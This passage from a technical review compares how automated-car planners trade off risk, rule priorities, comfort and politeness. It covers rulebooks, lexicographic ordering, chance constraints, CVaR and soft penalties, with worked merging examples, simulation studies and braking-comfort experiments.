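The planner sorts trajectories into four validity levels and chooses from the highest level that contains any. A trajectory that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk cannot count as fully valid. In the paper's example, overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the maximum and the car could stay behind them, so the planner rules out overtaking. If every available trajectory exceeded the maximum, the planner would still choose one, based on risk alone. The maximum is therefore a pass-or-fail rule at the top of a priority order, and it rules out a risky trajectory only when a better one is available.

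Among fully valid trajectories, the planner minimises a weighted sum of risk, discomfort and lost time, so a lower risk still counts in a trajectory's favour even below the threshold. The risk term includes the average risk across road users, the differences between their risks and the greatest possible harm to anyone, and it gives less weight to risks that road users bring on themselves.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights on these principles, and compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimises only the automated car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was similar under both planners, while other road users, particularly pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less risk under the ethical planner. In the simulated accidents, the advantage for pedestrians and cyclists largely disappeared, which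 the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents. The researchers left the discount for responsibility out of the test because the other traffic followed fixed paths.

They do not propose a value for the maximum. They think a consensus among all road users should set it, with the current safety of human driving as a first indication, although they expect the public to demand that automated cars be considerably safer. The simulations therefore support the structure of the planner but give no evidence about where the maximum should be.

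### Comparing a rulebook with people's judgements

Whether people's preferences follow an order of priority is partly an empirical question. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested a rulebook against human judgements of simulated driving. They created 92 traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. Annotators recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk watched videos of the automated car driving through the same scenario in two ways and picked the more reasonable one. The 65 annotators compared 1,682 pairs and gave 40,560 judgements, about 24 per pair.

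For each pair, the researchers calculated an agreement score. If n₁ annotators preferred one video and n₂ the other, the score is

|n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂).

It is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. The middle column of the table gives the size of the majority for each score.

| Agreement score | Share choosing the more popular video | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% | 180 |
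| Above 0.2, up to 0.4 | 60% to 70% | 146 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 70% to 80% | 325 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 80% to 90% | 268 |
| Above 0.8, up to 1 | 90% to 100% | 763 |

Annotators were nearly unanimous on 45% of pairs, but on 19% the majority was 70% or less. Some of that disagreement is probably about values and some is noise, and a single choice per pair cannot separate them. The proportions don't describe ordinary driving, because the researchers chose scenarios that force rules into conflict. They also required annotators to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and to pass a test on easy pairs, which leaves out people who know traffic only as pedestrians, cyclists or passengers.

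Subject-matter experts wrote the 14-rule rulebook without seeing these judgements. It left 118 pairs incomparable, mostly because it does not rank clearance on the car's left against clearance on its right. On the pairs it could compare, it matched the crowd's aggregate preference 78.9% of the time. The median annotator matched the aggregate 84.1% of the time, but this figure is slightly inflated because the annotators' own votes helped form the aggregate.

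The researchers also trained statistical models on the judgements. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the rules, reached 79.1%, and a random forest, which is more flexible but much harder to interpret, reached 82.3%. The rulebook scored 78.4% over all pairs when a small decision tree handled the incomparable ones. An order of priority that experts wrote in advance therefore predicted the crowd's choices about as well as weights fitted to those choices.

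That combined method was right on only 57.4% of the most evenly split pairs, compared with 86.8% of those with the most agreement. Much of the shortfall comes from how the test defines a right answer. The aggregate gives every drive a single score, so one video in each pair must count as better, even if the annotators split 12 to 12. No rulebook can do well on such pairs, and a high score on them would not mean that it had satisfied both groups of annotators.

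Individual pairs are more informative about priorities. In one pair, the first drive went slightly onto the wrong side of the road, and the second passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook places driving on the correct side above keeping clearance, so the second drive ranked better, but all 14 annotators preferred the first. Helou and colleagues suggest a form of tolerance that ignores violations of a higher-ranked rule below a threshold learned from data.

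Another pair tested the threshold at which a violation score rises above zero. One car changed lanes to give more room to pedestrians who were not on the road, and the other did not. The rulebook counted the second car's clearance as a violation, but all 14 annotators preferred that car, so the required clearance was probably too large.

The best evidence for strict priority comes from a choice between hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and hitting a vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle, and the rulebook ranked the two outcomes the same way. The logistic regression and the random forest both ranked them the opposite way, although the random forest was more accurate overall. Average accuracy is a poor measure of performance in rare, serious cases, and a ranking guarantees the answer in those cases.

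The use of simulated video limits the experiment's findings on comfort and courtesy. Helou and colleagues acknowledge that annotators find it hard to judge comfort and speed from a simulation, and the videos did not always make clear whether a collision had occurred. They concluded that the rulebook, which had no comfort rule, needed one. Other road users did not react to the automated car, so no video could show a driver behind it braking to let it in. The scenarios took place in sunny weather on two simple maps, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Extending the rulebook by hand would be laborious, since 14 rules already make 91 pairs to rank.

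### Computing the best trajectory

Most optimisation software minimises a single number, and no single number can represent a strict lexicographic order over continuous scores. A formula that ranked imposed braking ahead of delay would need a separate stretch of the number line for each level of braking, to rank the possible delays at that level. These stretches could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. Fractions can be numbered one by one and levels of braking cannot, so there are too many levels for each to have its own stretch.

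The planner usually minimises violations of the highest-priority rule first, keeps that result as a constraint while minimising violations of the next rule, and continues down the list. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) instead require the car to satisfy every rule and, if that is impossible, relax the rules starting with the lowest priority. They also use the method to grade driving afterwards. A trajectory fails if their software can find another with less serious violations under the priority order. This judges the car against what was achievable in the situation, so it can pass despite breaking a rule if the software finds nothing better.

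Solving for one priority tier at a time is slow. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested a rulebook with safety, legal and comfort tiers in a driving simulator. Solving the tiers in sequence took a median of 10.85 seconds per planning step, compared with 1.14 seconds for a single weighted sum. Both were too slow for a car that replans ten times a second, which has 0.1 seconds per step, but both were unoptimised prototypes.

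Solving one level at a time can also miss good plans because, as Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues point out in *Lexicographic Descent*, it optimises each level without regard to the ones below. For example, a search based only on collisions might settle on going in ahead of the other car. Later levels can only refine that manoeuvre, even if going in behind would have been equally safe and much smoother. Their method keeps all the rules in one weighted sum and gradually shrinks the weights of the lower-priority rules relative to the higher ones, so that it approaches the strict order. It performed better than the level-by-level method in a driving case study, but the mathematical guarantee is only that the search approaches points where no small change would improve the top rule.

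Halder and colleagues write their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that unfold over time, such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually pass the broken-down vehicle". Each formula yields a score that measures how far a trajectory is from satisfying it. The standard score reflects either the size of a violation or its duration. A car that leaves its lane to overtake and then returns can therefore get the same score as one that never returns, if both went equally far out. The researchers combine size and duration, which requires setting their relative weight for each rule.

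Their violation intervals turn every score into a whole number with a known maximum, and a single sum can then reproduce the priority order exactly. In their overtaking example, the collision score is 0 or 1, the progress score runs from 0 to 6 and the lane score from 0 to 3. The planner minimises

32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

The worst possible progress and lane scores add up to 4 × 6 + 3 = 27, so no combination of them can outweigh a collision. A trajectory that passes the broken-down vehicle and returns to its lane scores 0 for collision, 1 for progress and 1 for lane, which gives a total of 5. One that stays in its lane and makes little progress scores 0, 5 and 0, a total of 20. One that collides scores 1, 4 and 0, a total of 48.

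Across 1,750 traffic scenarios, this planner took an average of 0.38 seconds per solution, compared with 4.9 seconds for the level-by-level method. The level-by-level method also failed to find any solution in 51.3% of scenarios. These failures came from its implementation, in which the solver samples trajectories at random and discards those that do worse on a higher level, often leaving none. Where both methods found a solution, the quality was nearly identical.

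### When ordinary weights reproduce the order

For continuous scores, whether weights can reproduce a priority order depends on the situation. Hajieghrary and colleagues analyze this for convex problems, extending what is true of exact penalties on a single limit. Linear penalties can match the strict order with finite weights, but squared penalties cannot when the planner can gain by slightly breaking a higher-ranked rule. They use the term "certificate" for a proof that particular weights give the strictly ordered solution at a particular moment.

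Engineers often separate priorities by large factors, such as 100 for safety, 10 for legal rules and 1 for comfort. Hajieghrary and colleagues found certified weights for 11 of 14 types of traffic situation. In nine of those, the three weights were equal or in a ratio of about 2 to 1 to 1. A weight only has to be large enough that breaking a rule never improves the total score. How large that is depends on how much breaking the rule would help satisfy the others in that situation, which may have little to do with moral importance. In two situations where the researchers could check, the comfort weight had to be at least about 89, but the conventional setting was 10.

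Certificates also expire quickly. No single set of weights stayed valid at every sampled moment in any of the 14 types of situation. When the researchers checked one drive every tenth of a second, only 9 of 82 certificates were still valid at the next check, because the rules that constrained the car kept changing. A manufacturer therefore can't show that its cars follow a priority order just by publishing its weights.

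They propose using the weighted sum by default and solving level by level when a monitor detects signs that the certificate has lapsed. The monitor caught only 55% of lapses. Even so, in nine of 11 scenarios the combined planner did better over the whole drive, judged by the priority order, than solving level by level at every step. It tied in one scenario and did worse in the other. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, but it suggests that following the order strictly at each moment need not give the best result over a drive.

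Strict priority can also lead to much worse results on the lowest-ranked rules. Compared with an older planner that put all the rules in one tier, the level-by-level planner did better under the priority order in 12 of 16 scenarios, mostly because the car's outline overlapped less with other vehicles. But comfort violations rose by a median of 596%, to about seven times the older planner's level. A designer who finds that excessive can move comfort up the list or allow wider tolerances on the rules above it.

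## One merging decision under all four methods

The four methods can lead to different decisions about the same merge, even with the same predictions and the same limit on imposed braking. The following example uses invented numbers to make the differences easy to calculate.

An automated car on a slip road can merge now, ease off briefly and then merge, or wait for a long gap. The limit on imposed braking is 3 m/s².

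| Option | Delay (s) | Imposed braking and its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Merge now | 0 | 2 m/s² (96%), 4 m/s² (3%), 8 m/s² (1%) |
| Ease off first | 4 | 1 m/s² (94%), 3.5 m/s² (6%) |
| Wait | 15 | 0 m/s² (100%) |

Easing off exceeds the limit more often than merging now, but only slightly. Merging now carries a 1% chance of forcing an emergency stop.

### What each method selects

A **chance constraint** with a 5% risk level allows merging now, because the probability of exceeding the limit is 3% + 1% = 4%. It also allows waiting, at 0%, but rules out easing off, at 6%. The planner takes the quickest allowed option, so it merges now.

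**CVaR.** Let the planner average the worst 5% of outcomes and cap that average at 4 m/s². For merging now, the worst 5% contains the 1% at 8 m/s², the 3% at 4 m/s² and one more percentage point at 2 m/s²:

(1 × 8 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 2) ÷ 5 = 4.4 m/s².

For easing off, every outcome in the worst 5% is at 3.5 m/s², so their average is also 3.5 m/s². Easing off passes and merging now does not, so the planner eases off. With a cap of 3 m/s², waiting would have been the only option.

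**Soft penalty.** Here the planner adds a penalty for the expected excess over 3 m/s². This is 0.03 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.08 m/s² for merging now, 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03 for easing off and zero for waiting. With a weight of w seconds per m/s², the total costs are

- merge now: 0.08w
- ease off first: 4 + 0.03w
- wait: 15.

The planner merges now if w is below 80, eases off if w is between 80 and about 367, and waits if w is higher. An emergency stop exceeds the limit by 5 m/s², so it counts as much as 400 seconds of delay at w = 80 and about half an hour of delay at w ≈ 367.

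Under **lexicographic ordering** with expected excess ranked first and delay second, the planner waits, because only waiting has an expected excess of zero. With a tolerance of 0.03 m/s² on expected excess, easing off ties with waiting, and the planner eases off because that is 11 seconds quicker.

### How much depends on the thresholds

Most of the disagreement comes from the numbers rather than the methods. The table shows which settings lead to each option.

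| Method | Merge now | Ease off first | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint, limit 3 m/s² | ε of 4% or more | never | ε below 4% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | cap of 4.4 or more | cap from 3.5 to just under 4.4 | cap below 3.5 |
| Soft penalty | w below 80 | w from 80 to 367 | w above 367 |
| Lexicographic, on expected excess | tolerance of 0.08 or more | tolerance from 0.03 to just under 0.08 | tolerance below 0.03 |

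So if a manufacturer says only that its cars use CVaR, we learn little about how they merge. The table has one gap because, when the limit is 3 m/s², no risk level makes the chance-constrained planner ease off. Any level that allows a 6% chance of violation also allows merging now.

With ε at 3% and the original limit, only waiting passes, and the passenger loses 15 seconds. Raising the limit to 3.6 m/s² cuts the probability that easing off violates it from 6% to zero, so easing off passes and the delay falls to 4 seconds. At 4 m/s², only the emergency stop still counts as a violation, so merging passes too and the delay disappears.

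Hard methods produce jumps like this because changing a threshold has no effect until it passes an option's score, when that option becomes allowed or forbidden. In the example, raising the limit from 3 to 3.49 m/s² saves no time, but raising it to 3.5 saves 11 seconds. A planner with many intermediate options would usually make smaller jumps.

The soft penalty also switches abruptly from one option to another, but the two options score the same at the switching point. With w at 79, merging now scores 6.32 and easing off 6.37 (lower is better), so the wrong choice would be worse by the equivalent of only 0.05 seconds. With a chance constraint, lowering ε from 4% to 3.9% delays the passenger by 15 seconds. For the driver behind, the soft penalty's switch is still abrupt, because raising w past 80 replaces a small chance of an emergency stop with a larger chance of mild braking.

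Outcomes can also be far more sensitive to the weight than in this example. In *Risk Control of Traffic Flow Through Chance Constraints and Large Deviation Approximation*, Xu, Tong and Di (2026) control the speed of traffic on a simulated ring road, aiming for at most a 0.5% chance of excessive density. With a penalty on CVaR, one weight gave a violation probability of 0.58%, and a weight 1% smaller gave 52.96%. A chance constraint gave 0.53% without tuning. In a second test, which limited variation in speed, raising the weight by 1% took the violation probability from 0.54% to 99.99%.

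The solver may have caused much of that second jump. At the true optimum, a heavier penalty cannot reduce the rest of the cost, but here the rest of the cost fell from 0.0050 to 0.0012, so at least one of the two runs probably missed the best solution.

For lexicographic ordering, treating a wider range of scores as ties allows larger avoidable violations. Halder and colleagues measured this on an artificial problem with eight rules. In one case with five violation intervals per rule, the rounded scores allowed solutions that violated the rules by up to 0.9 more on average than strict ordering required, on a scale where the last interval began at 10. Across 10,000 random problems, the average excess shrank as they added intervals. They count all of this excess as error, although a tolerance is meant to allow some.

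### An error of one percentage point

A predicted tail probability can realistically be off by one percentage point. If a planner simulates 200 futures, its estimate of a 4% probability has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, even if the simulated drivers behave exactly like real ones.

Suppose that, for both merging now and easing off, the planner underestimates the probability of a bad outcome by one percentage point and overestimates the probability of the mildest outcome by the same amount. The table shows what the planner would choose with the correct probabilities, first with the added bad outcomes at 3.1 m/s² and then at 8 m/s².

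| Method | Original prediction | Extra point at 3.1 m/s² | Extra point at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint, ε = 5% | Merge now | Merge now | Merge now |
| CVaR, cap of 4 m/s² | Ease off | Ease off | Wait |
| Soft penalty, w = 200 | Ease off | Ease off | Wait |
| Lexicographic, tolerance 0.03 | Ease off | Wait | Wait |
| Lexicographic, no tolerance | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The chance constraint looks robust only because merging now was exactly one percentage point below the limit. With ε at 4.5%, either error would make the planner wait instead of merging now. The constraint gives the two errors equal weight, although the second doubles the rate of emergency stops from one merge in 100 to one in 50.

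CVaR magnifies the effect of a severe error. The extra point at 8 m/s² makes up a fifth of the worst 5%, which raises the average for easing off from 3.5 to 4.4 m/s². If CVaR covered only the worst 1%, the same point would raise the average from 3.5 to 8 m/s².

The soft penalty changes in proportion to the size of the error. The point at 8 m/s² adds 0.05 m/s² to the expected excess of both options, so the planner still switches between them at a weight of 80, but it starts waiting at about 138 instead of 367. The tolerance of 0.03 fails even with the mild error, because easing off was already at the limit. A tolerance of 0.04 would have worked with the mild error but not the severe one.

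If the planner doesn't know about the error, it keeps its original choice and the driver behind bears the extra risk.

### Published comparisons

Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, come closest to running this comparison in simulated traffic. They tested one planner with several ways of handling risk in the nuPlan simulator. One version minimised the expected value of a hand-written cost covering collisions, progress and comfort, which is close to a soft penalty. Another minimised the average of that cost over the worst half of outcomes (its CVaR). Two more minimised the expected cost but capped the predicted collision probability at 10% or at zero, and another considered only the worst prediction.

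The tests involved a pedestrian stepping into the road, alone or among other vehicles, and a driver running a red light. Each run is scored from 0 to 100, and it scores zero if the automated car is at fault in a collision, leaves the drivable area or makes too little progress. The first two columns of results split the lone-pedestrian test by the pedestrian's speed.

| Planner | Lone pedestrian, running | Lone pedestrian, walking | Pedestrian among vehicles | Red light | Overall |
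|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| CVaR, worst half | 68.3 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Collision probability at most 10% | 71.3 | 100.0 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| Collision probability zero | 74.4 | 92.8 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| Worst case | 91.9 | 49.0 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 79.4 |

CVaR had the best overall score of the five, but only because of the red-light test. Both collision caps beat it when the pedestrian was among other vehicles. At the red light, the 10% cap scored the same as having no cap. Zhao and Soatto suggest this cap was too loose to make a difference, because the plans it excluded already had a high expected cost.

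Tightening the cap to zero helped with the running pedestrian but hurt with the walking one. The car should pass a slow walker before they reach its lane, and if the planner brakes instead, the car may arrive while they are in it. More caution can therefore make a collision more likely, and a designer who looks only at how strict the threshold is would miss this.

Changing the predictions raised the score more than any of these rules did. Zhao and Soatto's own method also minimises expected cost, but 80% of its predictions assume that other road users move towards a collision. It scored 86.6 overall, 7.1 points above the same rule with ordinary predictions, while CVaR gained 4.0 points. These tests were all deliberately hostile, but on nuPlan's standard benchmark the baseline planners all scored between 91 and 92, so the choice of method may make little difference in ordinary driving.

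That study did not test lexicographic ordering, but *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives a worked example that combines a priority order with several risk measures. A car is travelling at 15 m/s with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead, and slowing down may encourage one of them to cross. If the car keeps its speed and lane, it has a 0.1% chance of hitting someone at 15 m/s. Slowing gently raises the chance to 1% but lowers the impact speed to about 13 m/s. The car can avoid any collision by braking to a stop or by moving a metre out of its lane. The rulebook ranks collisions first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them.

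A chance constraint of 0.1% lets the car keep its speed. A stricter one makes it brake to a stop, or move over if the designer allows it to leave the lane by a metre. The CVaR of the squared collision speed over the worst 0.1% of outcomes is 225 if the car keeps its speed and 175 if it slows gently. If the cap is between those values and the car may not leave its lane, it slows gently, because stopping would disrupt traffic more.

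That is a poor choice, because the car becomes ten times as likely to hit someone in exchange for a slightly slower impact. CVaR doesn't reflect the difference in likelihood because collisions make up all of the worst 0.1% of outcomes in both cases. Similarly, in the merging example, easing off would still have a CVaR of 3.5 m/s² even if it forced the other driver to brake that hard every time.

Two planners with the same priority order can also choose differently. Penlington and colleagues simulated 15 versions of a scene in which another car cuts in and brakes to join a queue. A planner that solved one rule at a time stayed behind the queue in all 15. Their planner, which combines all the rules in a single sum, changed lane in 14 and did better under the priority order in 13, with a tolerance of 0.001 per rule. But its average violation of the top rule, on collisions and clearance, was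 higher (0.0038 against 0.00006), so comparing averages instead of individual versions would favor the first planner.

### When no option is acceptable

Suppose the slip road is about to end, so the car can no longer wait. Merging now (4%) and easing off (6%) both fail the chance constraint with ε at 3%, and both also fail a CVaR cap of 3 m/s². The designer needs a fallback for each method.

*Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Handling Unanticipated Behaviors* (2024) falls back on minimising the probability of a violation when its planner cannot guarantee safety. This is reasonable when every violation is a potential collision. Applied to imposed braking, the same rule would select merging now, even though that is the only remaining option that can force an emergency stop. Minimising CVaR instead would select easing off.

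The other two methods need no fallback. With the soft penalty, the planner still merges now if the weight is below 80 and eases off if it is above 80. With lexicographic ordering, it eases off because that option has the smaller expected excess, unless the tolerance is at least 0.05 m/s², the difference between the two options' expected excesses.

| Method | Numbers it needs | What it ignores | When no option is acceptable |
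|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | Limit and risk level | How far an outcome exceeds the limit | Needs a separate fallback |
| CVaR constraint | Worst share and cap | Outcomes outside the worst share, and how common a bad outcome is once it fills that share | Needs a separate fallback |
| Soft penalty (linear) | Weight, and usually a limit | Whether the expected excess comes from many mild violations or a few severe ones | Selects the lowest total cost |
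| Lexicographic ordering | Priority order and tolerances | Differences within a tolerance, and any lower-ranked gain once a higher rule decides | Selects the least violation of the top rule, then the next |

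## Whether comfort and politeness have a natural cutoff

Most of the merging calculations used a limit of 3 m/s² on imposed braking, but 2 or 4 m/s² would have seemed as reasonable. Researchers could find the right limit by experiment if people's ratings changed abruptly at some level of braking. If ratings worsen gradually, they can measure how many people object at each level, but someone still has to decide how many objections are too many.

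Experiments mostly support the view that comfort changes gradually, without a natural cutoff. There is much less evidence on politeness, and its best-known limits come from regulators rather than from people's ratings.

### Comfort bands and limits in existing standards

ISO 2631-1, the international standard on how vibration affects people, describes how public transport passengers are likely to react to different levels of vibration.

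| Weighted vibration (m/s²) | Likely reaction |
|---|---|
| Below 0.315 | Not uncomfortable |
| 0.315 to 0.63 | A little uncomfortable |
| 0.5 to 1 | Fairly uncomfortable |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | Uncomfortable |
| 1.25 to 2.5 | Very uncomfortable |
| Above 2 | Extremely uncomfortable |

Neighbouring bands overlap above the first one. Vibration of 0.9 m/s², for example, is both "fairly uncomfortable" and "uncomfortable". The standard offers these bands as a rough guide and does not set a comfort limit. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) quotes the standard's warning that vibration people find unacceptable in one situation may be "pleasant or exhilarating in another".

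The comfort bands are also a poor fit for braking. *Validation of a Low-Cost Pavement Monitoring Inertial-Based System for Urban Road Networks* explains the calculation for vertical vibration. Engineers split the recording into 23 frequency bands from 0.5 to 80 Hz, weight each by how people respond to it, and combine the results into one figure. A smooth stop is a single slow push lasting several seconds, so most of it falls below that range, and a designer cannot use the table's 0.63 m/s² as a braking limit.

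ISO 15622 covers braking for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or a gap to the car ahead. Its full-speed-range requirements come from an older standard, ISO 22179. According to de Winkel and colleagues, ISO 22179 capped acceleration at 2 to 4 m/s², braking at 3.5 to 5 m/s² and the jerk at the start of braking at 2.5 to 5 m/s³, depending on speed, and gave no empirical grounds for these values. The third edition of ISO 15622, *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), adopted these requirements "with minor changes". ISO has since put a draft fourth edition to a ballot.

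*UN Regulation No. 79* (UNECE, 2018) sets limits for steering systems that change lane after the driver switches on the indicator. Such a system may add at most 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, and its sideways jerk, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 m/s³. A jerk of 20 m/s³ that lasts a tenth of a second therefore meets the jerk limit, because it averages only 4 m/s³ over the half second. Two of the planning papers described at the start limit peak jerk to about 1 m/s³, which is not directly comparable with a limit on a half-second average.

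### How discomfort rises with acceleration

De Winkel and colleagues wanted to replace such figures with measured ones. Their 23 participants, mostly young university staff and students, sat in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform with their eyes closed. Each felt 136 short pulses of motion, forwards, backwards or sideways, with peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s². The researchers planned peak jerks from 0.5 to 15 m/s³, but the platform had too little room for the 0.5 m/s³ pulses. Participants rated the discomfort of each pulse relative to a reference pulse worth 100. Afterwards they matched their numbers to seven labels, from "excellent" to "terrible".

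Discomfort rose with peak acceleration for 22 of the 23. In a model of the whole group, each additional 1 m/s² worsened the rating of a smooth forward pulse by about 2.3 of the seven categories, and of a sideways pulse by about 3. The straight line is partly an assumption of that model, but a second model that left the spacing between categories free gave similar results. It put the boundaries for forward pulses here:

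| Label | Peak acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Up to 0.28 |
| Very good | Up to 0.56 |
| Good | Up to 0.89 |
| So-so | Up to 1.23 |
| Bad | Up to 1.89 |
| Very bad | Up to 2.12 |
| Terrible | Above 2.12 |

The boundaries are 0.10 m/s² lower for backward motion, which braking produces, and 0.25 m/s² lower for sideways motion. De Winkel and colleagues suggest treating the top of "so-so", 1.23 m/s², as the limit of acceptable acceleration. Stopping at "good" would lower the limit to 0.89 m/s², and allowing "bad" would raise it to 1.89 m/s². The same ratings therefore support limits that differ by a factor of two, and they give no reason to choose one label over another as the cutoff.

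The vibration model in ISO 2631 explained a median of only 24% of the variation in a participant's ratings. It predicts more discomfort at higher frequencies over the range tested, but participants found the faster, shorter pulses less uncomfortable. The same standard's model of how shocks affect the spine explained 61%, and a model of how people sense motion explained 64%. Both closely follow peak acceleration. The study's statistical model explained 75%, partly because it included the direction of motion.

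The experiment cannot establish a jerk limit. For a given peak acceleration, a pulse with more jerk also ends sooner, so the effects of jerk and duration are hard to separate. Higher jerk went with less discomfort for 12 participants and more for six. Some said afterwards that the short pulses were over too quickly to matter, while others disliked the stronger kick. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain the difference.

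The pulses also differed from ordinary braking. The longest lasted about 2.5 seconds and pushed first one way and then the other, whereas a car braking from 50 km/h to a stop at 1.5 m/s² pushes its passengers the same way for over nine seconds.

### Reading a limit from a rating curve

Suppose researchers ask a large group to rate stops at many levels of braking, and the share who call braking of a m/s² uncomfortable is

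1 / (1 + exp(−(a − 2) / 0.4)).

This invented curve climbs slowly at first, is steepest at 2 m/s² and then levels off. To turn it into a limit, the designer chooses the share of people who should be content, c, and solves for a:

a = 2 − 0.4 · ln(c / (1 − c)).

| Share content | Limit (m/s²) | Distance to stop from 50 km/h (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 48 |
| 75% | 1.56 | 62 |
| 90% | 1.12 | 86 |
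| 99% | 0.16 | about 600 |

The ratings determine the curve, but the designer has to choose a point on it. The steepest point is where half the group objects, which doesn't make it a natural cutoff. Trying to satisfy almost everyone soon leads to unreasonable behaviour, such as starting to brake 600 metres before a junction.

A natural cutoff would make the curve much steeper. If the 0.4 in the formula were 0.04, the limits for 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% would be 2.00, 1.96, 1.91 and 1.82 m/s². The stopping distance would vary by only about 5 metres, so the choice of share would hardly matter.

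A group's discomfort curve could be gradual even if each person had a sharp cutoff, with the cutoffs spread between 1 and 3 m/s². To tell whether individual discomfort is also gradual, researchers need many ratings from each person, which de Winkel and colleagues collected. With the median slope from their model, the chance that a participant rates a pulse worse than "so-so" rises from 10% to 90% over about 0.77 m/s². That is nearly half the range they tested, so the typical participant had no sharp cutoff either. Some of this gradual rise probably comes from participants giving numbers inconsistently rather than from uncertainty about comfort.

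Their category boundaries also depend on a chosen probability. They set the log-odds at 0.5, which means a 62% chance that the rating falls in the stated category or a better one. Requiring a 90% chance would lower the upper limit of "so-so" from 1.23 to about 0.93 m/s².

Real data from trains show the same dependence. De Winkel and colleagues describe a Swedish study by Förstberg (2000) in which 20% of passengers reported discomfort at a sideways acceleration of 0.84 m/s² and 50% at 1.18 m/s². If those two points lie on a curve of the same form as the invented one, keeping reported discomfort to 10% of passengers would require a limit of about 0.64 m/s². Förstberg also processed the recordings with a different filter, which gave an acceleration threshold of 0.52 m/s² and roughly doubled or tripled the jerk threshold. A comfort limit is therefore incomplete without the share of people it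 is meant to satisfy and the method of measurement.

### Ratings from more realistic drives

Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, tested braking in a real automated car on a German test track. Their 36 participants sat in the driver's seat while the car slowed for two bends, a speed limit sign and a stop sign. It braked in one of three ways:

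| Profile | Peak braking (m/s²) | How the braking builds up |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1.0 | Steadily, with a jerk of 0.6 m/s³ |
| Gentle two-step | 1.0 | To 0.5 m/s², held for two seconds, then slowly to the peak |
| Firm two-step | 1.5 | To 0.5 m/s², held for two seconds, then faster to the peak |

The two-step profiles imitate a professional chauffeur, who typically eased off the accelerator and let the car coast for about two seconds before braking.

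On a scale from 1 (uncomfortable) to 7 (comfortable), all three profiles averaged above 6 in every situation. The differences between them narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The situation had a clearer effect, with ratings averaging 6.61 at the stop sign and between 6.30 and 6.38 elsewhere. Participants ranked the gentle two-step profile first significantly more often than the firm one, but not significantly more often than the one-step profile. They generally found all three smooth and natural, but some called the one-step profile jerky or unnatural.

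These ratings are hard to reconcile with a fixed cutoff near 1.2 m/s². Braking at 1.5 m/s² falls in the "bad" range in the simulator, yet passengers on the track were happy with it. On the track, braking built up more slowly and had a visible cause, and passengers met the same four braking situations on repeated laps. De Winkel's simulator participants had their eyes closed and said that not knowing what was coming was itself uncomfortable. Vision alone may not explain the gap, because comfort ratings on the track did not change significantly when passengers played a smartphone game. The simulator participants also judged each pulse against the others, which may have encouraged them to use the whole scale.

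The track study included no braking that most people disliked, so it covers only the flat beginning of a rating curve. It suggests that a limit for this kind of braking could be at least 1.5 m/s², but it doesn't establish what the limit should be.

Earlier studies recommend different figures for comfortable braking. Horn and colleagues cite comfortable peaks from 0.5 to 1.3 m/s² and a test-track study by Scherer and colleagues (2016) that advises braking no harder than 1.0 m/s². In that study, participants preferred a straightforward stop with a peak of 1.35 m/s² to a gradual, human-like one with a peak of 0.81 m/s², which they felt began too early. Gentler braking is therefore not always more comfortable, and a car that slows long before a stop sign can annoy both its passengers and the driver behind.

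Peng, Wei and colleagues studied more kinds of motion in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (2025). Twenty-four people rode in a moving simulator with a realistic view of a British road. They experienced three automated driving styles on 24 sections of road and rated each for comfort and naturalness, from −5 to +5. Two styles were recordings of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive. The third came from a machine-learning program that kept closer to the middle of the lane and changed speed often.

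Sideways and turning movements affected comfort more clearly than acceleration and braking. Participants also felt more comfortable when the car's speed, jerk along the road, position in the lane and turning resembled their own driving. If comfort depends on that resemblance, the same ride can be acceptable to one passenger and not to another, so no single figure separates acceptable rides from unacceptable ones. Participants also found driving that resembled their own more natural, but this result is less informative because the researchers had defined a natural style as the one "closest to your own driving". With only three driving styles, many features changed together, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of any one.

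### How much braking a lane change may impose

For politeness, UN Regulation 79 contains an explicit number. A lane change is "critical", and the system must call it off, if an approaching vehicle would have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, to stay at least one second behind. UNECE converts this into a minimum distance at the start of the lane change:

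S = (v_rear − v) · t_B + (v_rear − v)² / (2a) + v · t_G.

v is the speed of the car changing lane, v_rear is the speed of the approaching vehicle, t_B is the 0.4-second delay, a is 3 m/s² and t_G is the one-second gap. The first term is the distance lost before the other driver brakes, the second is the distance lost while they brake, and the third is the gap that must remain.

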